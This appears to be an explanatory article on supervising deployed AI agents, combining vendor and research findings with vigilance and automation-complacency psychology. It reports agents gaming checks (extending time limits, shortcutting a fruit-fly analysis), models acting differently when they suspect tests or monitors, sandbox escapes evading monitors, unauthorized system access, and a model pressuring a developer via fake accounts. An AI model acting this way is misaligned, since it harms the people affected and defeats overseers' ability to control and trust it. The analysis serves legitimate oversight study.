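# Does supervised public deployment of AI agents produce real oversight or mostly false reassurance?

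## What does it mean to release an AI agent under human supervision?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or other software. While a chatbot replies with text, an agent can also edit files, send email or change a database, and it chooses many of the steps itself. In supervised deployment, a company releases a partly autonomous system like this to the public, acknowledges that it carries risks, and names a human, usually the customer, as the person in charge, with the job of watching the system and stepping in. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies now sell agents this way.

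### One session with a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives "fix the failing tests" as an example request. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program still behaves as it should. Suppose a programmer makes this request for an online shop's code, and has set the agent to plan first and ask before it acts. The session then runs roughly as follows, and she can intervene in some way at every step.

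1. She types the goal. Before sending it she can narrow it, add background or forbid certain commands.
2. The agent reads the relevant files and writes a plan. She can accept the plan, edit its text or ask for a different one.
3. The agent asks to run the tests. This is a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before the agent takes one particular action. She can approve or refuse.
4. The tests run. She can press the Escape key, which cancels the command and leaves the agent waiting for instructions.
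5. The results arrive, the agent traces the error to one file and asks to edit it. She can read the proposed change before she answers.
6. The agent asks to run the tests again, they pass, and it reports that it has finished. She can read through the changes, try out the shop herself or rewind the files to an earlier state.

Rewinding works because the software copies each file before the agent edits it. Anthropic warns that these copies cover only file changes. If the agent had altered a live database or put a new version of the shop online, rewinding would not undo that.

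A programmer who installs Claude Code today gets this session only if she chooses the setting that Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls Manual, in which the user answers each prompt. New sessions in a terminal now start in auto mode, where a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it rates as risky. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, by default edits files and runs commands freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that usually matches the project folder. Codex prompts the user only when it needs to reach outside that area or use the network, so the prompt at step 3 would normally not appear.

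### Approving, watching and reviewing

"Supervision" covers three activities that place different demands on a person. In the first, the user approves each action, and the agent waits until she answers. This gives her the most control in theory, but it also takes the most effort. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that one instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. An agent that needs a click for each action saves its user little work, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts.

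In watch-and-interrupt supervision, the agent keeps working while the user follows along and stops it if something looks wrong. The user has to notice problems unaided and in time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand passed 45 minutes in January 2026. The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many dangers users averted. When Anthropic had its model sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

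Reviewing an agent's work after the agent has finished suits mistakes that the user can still reverse, but it can be laborious. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user checking how they reached their answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

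The supervision users get does not always match what a product advertises. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, in July 2025 with the assurance "you're always in control", and told users that it would request permission before consequential actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way to approve or refuse what agent mode did in that browser. For instance, it opened Gmail, which ChatGPT otherwise needed permission to do. They also saw Anthropic's Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, although the "Needs approval" setting was on. Both companies update their products often, so these behaviors may have changed. The study examined permissions, so it does not show how well OpenAI keeps its other promise, that users can interrupt the agent or take over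 the browser.

### What a supervisor needs

A user who gives an agent a task also lets it make some of the decisions about how to do it. Passi and Singh describe a goal-plan-execution gap between what the user asked for and what the agent does. The agent turns the goal into a plan and then the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. Their example is the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments, and when experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

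In Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding agent sessions, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as done, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Both figures are estimates based on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. Even so, the person in charge of the agent typically did not choose most of the concrete steps she was responsible for.

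Passi and Singh set out four conditions for supervising such a system effectively. Applied to the online shop, they look like this:

- Knowledge: the programmer understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. She knows, say, that an agent may get a test to pass by changing the test.
- Observation: she can see and interpret what it is doing, including which files it has touched and on what assumptions.
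- Control: she can limit it in advance, for example by barring it from the test files and the customer database.
- Intervention: she can halt, redirect or reverse the work before a small error grows into a large one.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, because users who can't tell that something is wrong won't know to stop the agent. Passi and Singh found that builders of the products they observed put most effort into intervention and some into control, but neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what an agent has done. Oversight is nominal when the supervisor lacks the knowledge, visibility, control or time to change what happens, and it may also leave the user with the blame.

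The conditions come from a framework and from fieldwork, mainly in one computational biology laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not measure how often supervision fails when one of them is missing. The fieldwork does show how a careful person can miss a failure. The laboratory asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers knew enough to recognise a wrong method, but at first they looked only at the result, and they found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps.

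### Protection and evidence

Human supervision of an AI agent has two purposes, though companies and their critics often speak as if it had only one. The first is protection, which means that the human prevents harm or limits it as it happens. The second is to gather evidence from supervised use about how safe the agent is, which helps the developer decide whether to fix it, restrict it or give it more freedom.

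Protection and learning can each succeed while the other fails. Suppose the agent working on the online shop asks to run a command that would erase the customer database, and the programmer reads it and refuses. The refusal protects the database, but whether Anthropic learns anything from it depends on what happens to the record. Anthropic's study of harmful actions in real sessions in May and June 2026 covered only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and only from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A refusal in any other session would have added nothing to that study.

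Supervision can also fail to protect users but still teach the developer about its model. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared body of code. Nobody stopped the deletion, but Anthropic still learned from the log entry that its model takes initiative its users did not intend. The company cited the case when it explained why it had built auto mode.

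### Counting what a supervisor catches

Two rates describe how well a supervisor, human or software, performs. The catch rate is the share of dangerous or wrong actions the supervisor stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
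| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 99 | 891 | 990 |

The supervisor catches 8 of the 10 dangerous actions, a catch rate of 80 percent, and stops 99 of the 990 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Judging a supervisor requires both rates, because refusing everything gives a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless, and a supervisor can avoid false alarms entirely by approving everything. Because dangerous actions are rare, even a modest false alarm rate means that most stops are needless. In this example, only 8 of the 107 stopped actions, about one in thirteen, are dangerous.

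The table also shows why protection and evidence need separate tests. The number of harms that get through equals the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts times the share the supervisor misses. In the table that is 10 × 0.2, or two harms. A safer agent that attempted only two dangerous actions would also produce two harms if its supervisor caught neither. A developer who counts only harms cannot tell these cases apart, although the agent in the table would do five times as much damage without supervision.

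Published figures tend to fill in only part of such a table. In the test that Anthropic reported when it made auto mode the default, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 143 of them (13.6 percent) stopped it. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate for either.

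### The precedent of partly automated cars

Partly automated driving, known as Level 2, is the closest large precedent for the public supervising a fallible AI agent, and people have about a decade of experience with it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot, on sale since 2015, is the best-known example. Like an agent's user, the driver is an ordinary customer who has handed over the continuous work but must still step in when needed, and may go a long time without having to. Aircraft have had autopilots for far longer, but specially trained professionals supervise them.

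In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, discusses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It argues that human judgment is a safeguard in unforeseen situations only if the operator has enough time to react and a helpful interface.

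Supervising a car and supervising an agent seem to differ most in how much time the supervisor has to decide. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second, and the driver cannot stop it instantly to think. A permission prompt waits until the user answers, so she may have minutes where a driver has seconds. Much of this advantage disappears when the agent runs without prompts. With a median run of 45 seconds and around ten actions per instruction, someone watching has, very roughly, a few seconds for each action.

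A failure on the road can kill within moments, whereas agents mostly do digital damage, which varies widely in severity. On the ten-point scale that Anthropic used to grade harmful sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking the company's entire source code scores 10. Digital failures are also easier to miss than a crash. In the fruit fly laboratory, moving data between two programming languages that count from different starting numbers could shift every label by one video frame, while the code ran without errors and the graph still looked plausible.

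Anyone can open an account with an AI company, without anything like the licence that drivers need. Software professionals are still the largest group using Claude Code, but Anthropic's study also found users in business, finance, the arts, management and the sciences. Outside software, management, sales and legal occupations were growing fastest. A lawyer who has an agent write a script for checking contracts may know exactly what the script should find but not what the commands in the prompts do.

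Finally, a user can reverse much of what an agent does, while a driver cannot undo a collision. In a random sample of 998,481 agent actions by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, for instance because the agent had emailed a customer. A model produced this estimate, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Still, by that estimate, reviewing the finished work would have been too late for about 8,000 actions in the sample.

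## Why release agents before they can be trusted to work alone?

The leading developers release agents that still need supervision, although it seems more cautious to keep them in the laboratory until they don't, since users cannot undo everything an agent does. These developers follow a policy of iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system in steps, studies what happens when people use it, and adjusts the system and its safeguards before the next step. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that it had grounded its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, in "science-driven assessments, iterative deployment, and continuous refinement".

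### The case for learning in public

Supporters argue first that real use reveals failures that tests miss, because customers bring old code, mislabelled files and vague instructions that the company's test designers did not anticipate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore lists post-release monitoring, insights from models already in use and investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to a risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. One of those arguments is the company's experience with earlier models.

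Gradual release also gives institutions time to adapt. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies this idea to law. It proposes that governments agree on safeguards now and then proceed by "learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". It also recommends giving advanced AI early to those who defend computer systems, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable tools.

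Supporters also expect autonomy to grow as users come to trust an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. It believes models could already handle more autonomy than people give them, and it recommends more monitoring after release but no rule that a human must approve every action.

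These figures show that experienced users give the agent more freedom, but they don't show that the agent is reliable enough to justify it. People harmed by an agent's mistakes may quit long before their 750th session, and those who stay may have been more trusting from the start.

In 2026, OpenAI changed its view of when the danger begins. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, models with High capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only those at the higher Critical level also needed them during development. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that as models improve, "the risks associated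 with developing and testing them internally also grow". It had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

In September, OpenAI rated a model as Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. The developer of such a model has to learn a lot about it before any customer uses it.

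### When a model suspects a test

Another argument for release is that pre-release tests may not show how a model normally behaves. Recent models often suspect they are being evaluated, and may behave differently when they do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, examines leading models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

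A model can consider that it might be in a test and carry on as before, so the effect on its behavior matters more than how often it does so. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring that effect. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript for whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored high in 43 percent of transcripts, against 36 percent for the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

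*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Because peralice chose the hint that had seemed most telling in earlier work, the size of the drop is no guide to ordinary tests. The experiment does suggest that a clean test result can depend on the model recognizing that it is being tested.

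The same doubt makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or the newer models recognizing the evaluation.

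A model may also behave worse when it suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) rebuilt the July incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since the suspicion may have produced it.

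Real use can supply some of the missing evidence, but less than the argument for early release implies. UK AISI also found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether a monitor is watching, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its December findings. A good record under supervision is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would act alone, which is what a developer most needs to know before giving it more freedom. Developers can also gather evidence from real use without a public release, by having the agent work for their own staff.

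### The case against

Critics of early release object that it puts people at risk who never agreed to it. A programmer who installs an agent has agreed to try it, but the customers in her shop's database have not, and neither has anyone who receives an email that the agent sends. The software developer in the UK AISI incident had no part in the evaluation, although keeping the model from the public would not have protected him, because the incident happened during a test. Still, public release makes such encounters more common and makes users responsible for preventing them. Passi and Singh object that companies rely on users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise, so users risk becoming "liability sponges" for failures that others helped cause.

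Critics also doubt that developers time each release by what they learned from the last one, because competitors are releasing too. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* called this a reflection of growing competitive pressure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company now argues that a lab holding back on its own can fall behind, and that it wants developers to adopt common limits.

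Until they do, outsiders depend largely on each company to enforce its own rules. Fortune (2026) noted in July that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary, although EU law requires leading developers to adopt such a policy. It also reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed the point where the framework requires it to halt development. OpenAI has paused training twice since then, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage, so it does not always give in to commercial pressure. But both pauses followed incidents that OpenAI had noticed, so they are weak evidence of what it does when nothing seems wrong.

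A further objection is that people easily take quiet periods as proof of safety. An agent that never fails leaves the same record as one whose failures nobody notices. A user who switches off approvals after hundreds of smooth sessions is relying on such a record, and so, in part, is Anthropic when it argues from experience with earlier models. Anthropic also cites its training methods, experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an alignment assessment, though it concedes that test awareness may be more common than it believes. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and the remaining failures are harder to spot.

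### From a failure to a verified fix

The underlying disagreement between supporters and critics is whether failures in use lead to safer agents. Each failure has to pass through several steps before it can make agents safer. In the hypothetical example below, agents fail 320 times, and half of the remaining failures make it through each step.

| Step | Cases left |
|---|---|
| A failure occurs | 320 |
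| Someone notices it | 160 |
| That person reports it to the developer | 80 |
| The developer finds the cause | 40 |
| The developer makes a fix | 20 |
| The developer checks that the fix works | 10 |

If each of the five steps loses half the cases, 310 of the 320 failures end up without a verified fix, even though the loss at any single step may not look disastrous. One very weak step can do as much damage. If people notice only one failure in twenty and each of the four later steps keeps nine in ten cases, again only ten or eleven failures get a verified fix. Perfecting all the later steps would raise that number to just 16.

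A weak link also makes it harder for the developer to judge the agent's reliability, because the developer sees the 80 reports and not the 320 failures. Suppose a new version of the agent fails 640 times, but users now trust it more and notice only a quarter of the failures. If they still report half of what they notice, the developer still receives 80 reports and sees no sign that the agent fails twice as often.

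Public release is good at exposing frequent, visible faults and much worse at exposing rare or hard-to-notice ones. Supporters of release can reply that failures recur, so the developer needs to catch a fault only once. In the table, each failure has a one in 32 chance of reaching a verified fix. If each occurrence has an independent chance, the probability that at least one leads to a fix is about 96 percent for a fault that shows up 100 times, but about 6 percent for one that shows up twice. The chances are also not independent when something about the failure itself hides it. The agent in the fruit fly laboratory took a shortcut that gave a plausible answer, and the hundredth such answer would look as plausible as the first.

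A company that monitors an agent closely can detect a failure, stop it and respond to its cause quickly. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how an agent in training on OpenAI's research systems contacted an outside chatbot on September 20, 2026. The agent sent it questions by exploiting a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. It continues to test its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Stopping the run may still have taken longer than planned,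 since OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

Anthropic's experience shows that the chain can fail at the second step even when a company holds the full record. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, was found only in August, while staff were gathering material for METR, a research organization that assesses AI risks. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else of similar severity. In public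 use, noticing and reporting incidents depend much more on the customer.

Software that monitors agents may also be becoming less able to catch misbehavior. UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This version had its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that help monitors catch a model are weakening, some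 faster than the researchers had expected.

### Release in stages

Developers who widen access gradually can find some failures before the public encounters them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes its current practice as having three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards precedes each move to the next stage. The table separates limited from general access and draws on 日本時事新聞's account.

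| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Layered isolation from the internet, monitoring of all use, and a central switch that stops output within 35 seconds |
| Staff use | Employees, for real work | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can catch the model, the same misuse filters as in the public version, and monitoring of all use |
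| Limited users | Approved security defenders and life scientists | Vetting of each applicant |
| General release | The public | Further alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, published results, and outside testing of the most capable models |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff use removes much of that isolation by giving the model access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing staff use, the company tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier work with its coding agent to see how the new model tends to behave. Employees who use the agent must normally run Auto-Review, which checks potentially dangerous actions and hands them back to the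 user.

Staff use weakens the claim that only the public can reveal how an agent behaves in real work, but OpenAI's employees are not typical customers. General release brings in a much wider range of people, tasks and computer systems, including users who want the model to do harm. OpenAI therefore keeps investigating after release, using both people and AI agents to look for misuse by users and misbehavior by the model. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, an internal safety group decides.

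The requirements for general release cover the model and the company's own safeguards. To meet them, OpenAI does not have to show that ordinary users can catch the agent's mistakes, although it has told those users that they are always in control.

OpenAI's plans for more formal proof have a similar gap. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents during training, but not supervision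 by customers.

The company that wants to release a model also largely judges whether the evidence is good enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside scrutiny is growing. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic had METR review the misalignment section of its August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. They worked from the report alone, so they could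 examine Anthropic's argument but not the underlying records.

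## Why does attention fade when a machine rarely fails?

A permission prompt protects the user only if she is still reading carefully when a dangerous request arrives. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare events, such as radar operators and baggage screeners, and have found several separate reasons why they miss them. People get worse at detecting these events the longer they watch. They also search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, and they check a machine less when it has kept working. Someone who no longer does a job by hand gradually loses the skill to take it over and knows less about the current state of the work. All of this can happen to the same supervisor, but the remedies differ, since a break can restore a tired observer's attention but not a lost skill.

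### Watching the clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the resulting experiment. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour spells with a half-hour break between them.

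Participants missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes and kept missing them for the rest of the session. Those who took the break recovered fully. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also tested whether people could resist it. One group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply once the message arrived. He told another group that an aircraft would enter a danger zone, where they should be on high alert and expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

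The decline can set in much faster when the target is hard to see. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) gave 595 students a nine-minute test in which characters flashed on a screen for 40 milliseconds each. The students had to press a key for a zero, which was one character in six, and ignore forward and backward letter Ds. In the fitted model, the share of zeros caught by students who received no feedback fell by about 3 percentage points with each successive block of the test, and was about 13 points lower in the fifth and last block than in the first.

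These are averages over many people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that the typical curve, which drops steeply at first and then more slowly, rarely fits a single person well. A company therefore could not use the curve to predict when a particular user will stop paying attention.

### Exhausted, bored or saving effort

Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls depletion the predominant explanation. On this view, watching for rare signals is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which only rest can replenish. Studies supporting this view have found that detection declines more steeply when the task is more demanding and when people have slept too little.

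A rival explanation is that watching is too easy, and the monotony bores people until their minds wander. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on one undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and others in which people reported more stray thoughts as the session went on. Each explanation may be right about different tasks. One study found a marked decline under low and high mental load but none under intermediate load, although later work has not always reproduced this.

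According to a third group of theories, the decline is rational. A person's capacity for attention stays the same, but she weighs, usually without noticing, the benefit of watching against other uses of her attention. If nothing ever happens, she gains very little by watching. On this account, a programmer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands would be right nearly every time to think about something else.

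Robison and colleagues designed their experiment to separate depletion from the theories in which people redirect their attention. Every student had a ten-second pause between blocks, but about half of them also saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished. If attention simply runs out, such feedback might raise performance throughout, but it should not stop the decline. The researchers measured sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items, as

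d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the observer responds to targets and non-targets equally often. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by only 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same pauses, so extra rest cannot explain the difference.

The result is evidence against a simple version of depletion, at least in a test this short. Robison and colleagues acknowledge that attention may still have run down in both groups, while feedback kept the students applying enough of what remained. They also found that students became more reluctant to report a target as time passed. In an earlier experiment by McCarley and Yamani, this reluctance accounted for most of the decline. Some observers who seem to have stopped seeing the signals may instead want stronger evidence before they report them.

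### When the target is rare

Mackworth's skips were over in a second, but an X-ray image, like a permission prompt, stays on the screen until the person has decided. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points to this difference between classic vigilance tests and medical screening. In breast cancer screening, only three or four women in every thousand have the disease. Having time to look does not solve the problem, because people who rarely find a target stop looking sooner.

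Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect with simulated airport baggage. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets, using data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. The game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these 30 items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Since players encountered both kinds in the same game, general tiredness is unlikely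 to explain so large a gap.

Haste may explain part of the effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they often correct their mistakes if they can change an answer. But making people wait before they answer does not remove the effect, according to the review of earlier attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Using an eye tracker to show searchers which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not help either. A user who must wait five seconds before approving an agent's command might therefore still not read any more of it.

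### Trusting a machine that has worked

In baggage search, people adjust to how often a target appears. Automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked, depends on what people believe about the machine. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) studied it with 24 adults in a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the participants had to catch the ones the software missed. The experimenters told everyone that the software was imperfect.

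For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant: it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 for the others. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the changeable software soon caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the steady software continued to do badly. When the experimenters turned off the automatic correction for the last 20 minutes, the group used to steady software improved but never caught up with the other group.

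*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a follow-up with 40 people, found that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. People monitored very well when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the software was. They became complacent when they had other work to do, as people who delegate a task to an agent usually do.

These experiments give only limited support to the idea that people supervise a machine less well when it is more reliable. In the 1992 study, people whose software steadily caught 14 of 16 malfunctions did no worse than those whose software steadily caught only 9. People did worse when the software's reliability was constant, but the level of reliability made no significant difference within that range. The rarity of failures cannot explain the result either, since people with seven malfunctions to catch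 in each block did no better than people with two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even with software that is 99 to 100 percent reliable, but they did not test such software.

### Losing the skill and the thread

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on chemical plants and flight decks to explain why supervisors may fail even after they notice a fault. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then handle the hardest situations with almost no practice at the ordinary ones.

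The finer points of manual skill, such as timing, decay first. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but one who has spent months watching a machine may overshoot and make the process swing back and forth. She then cannot easily tell whether the original fault or her own corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

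The operator also needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. Someone who has to take over from a machine immediately can't prepare this way and must act on very little information. An agent that pauses at a prompt gives its user time to catch up, but the user has to choose to use that time, and after a long run may have dozens of actions to reconstruct.

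Oversight is also harder when the machine was given the job because it does it better than a person. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The fruit fly researchers made much the same mistake when they first checked their agent's answer but not its method.

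### What rest, pay and training can change

Rest is the best-supported remedy for the decline in attention. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and later studies found full or partial recovery. Letting people set their own pace can also help. The evidence on money is less consistent. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of payment can slow the decline, while Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which rewards improved performance only briefly.

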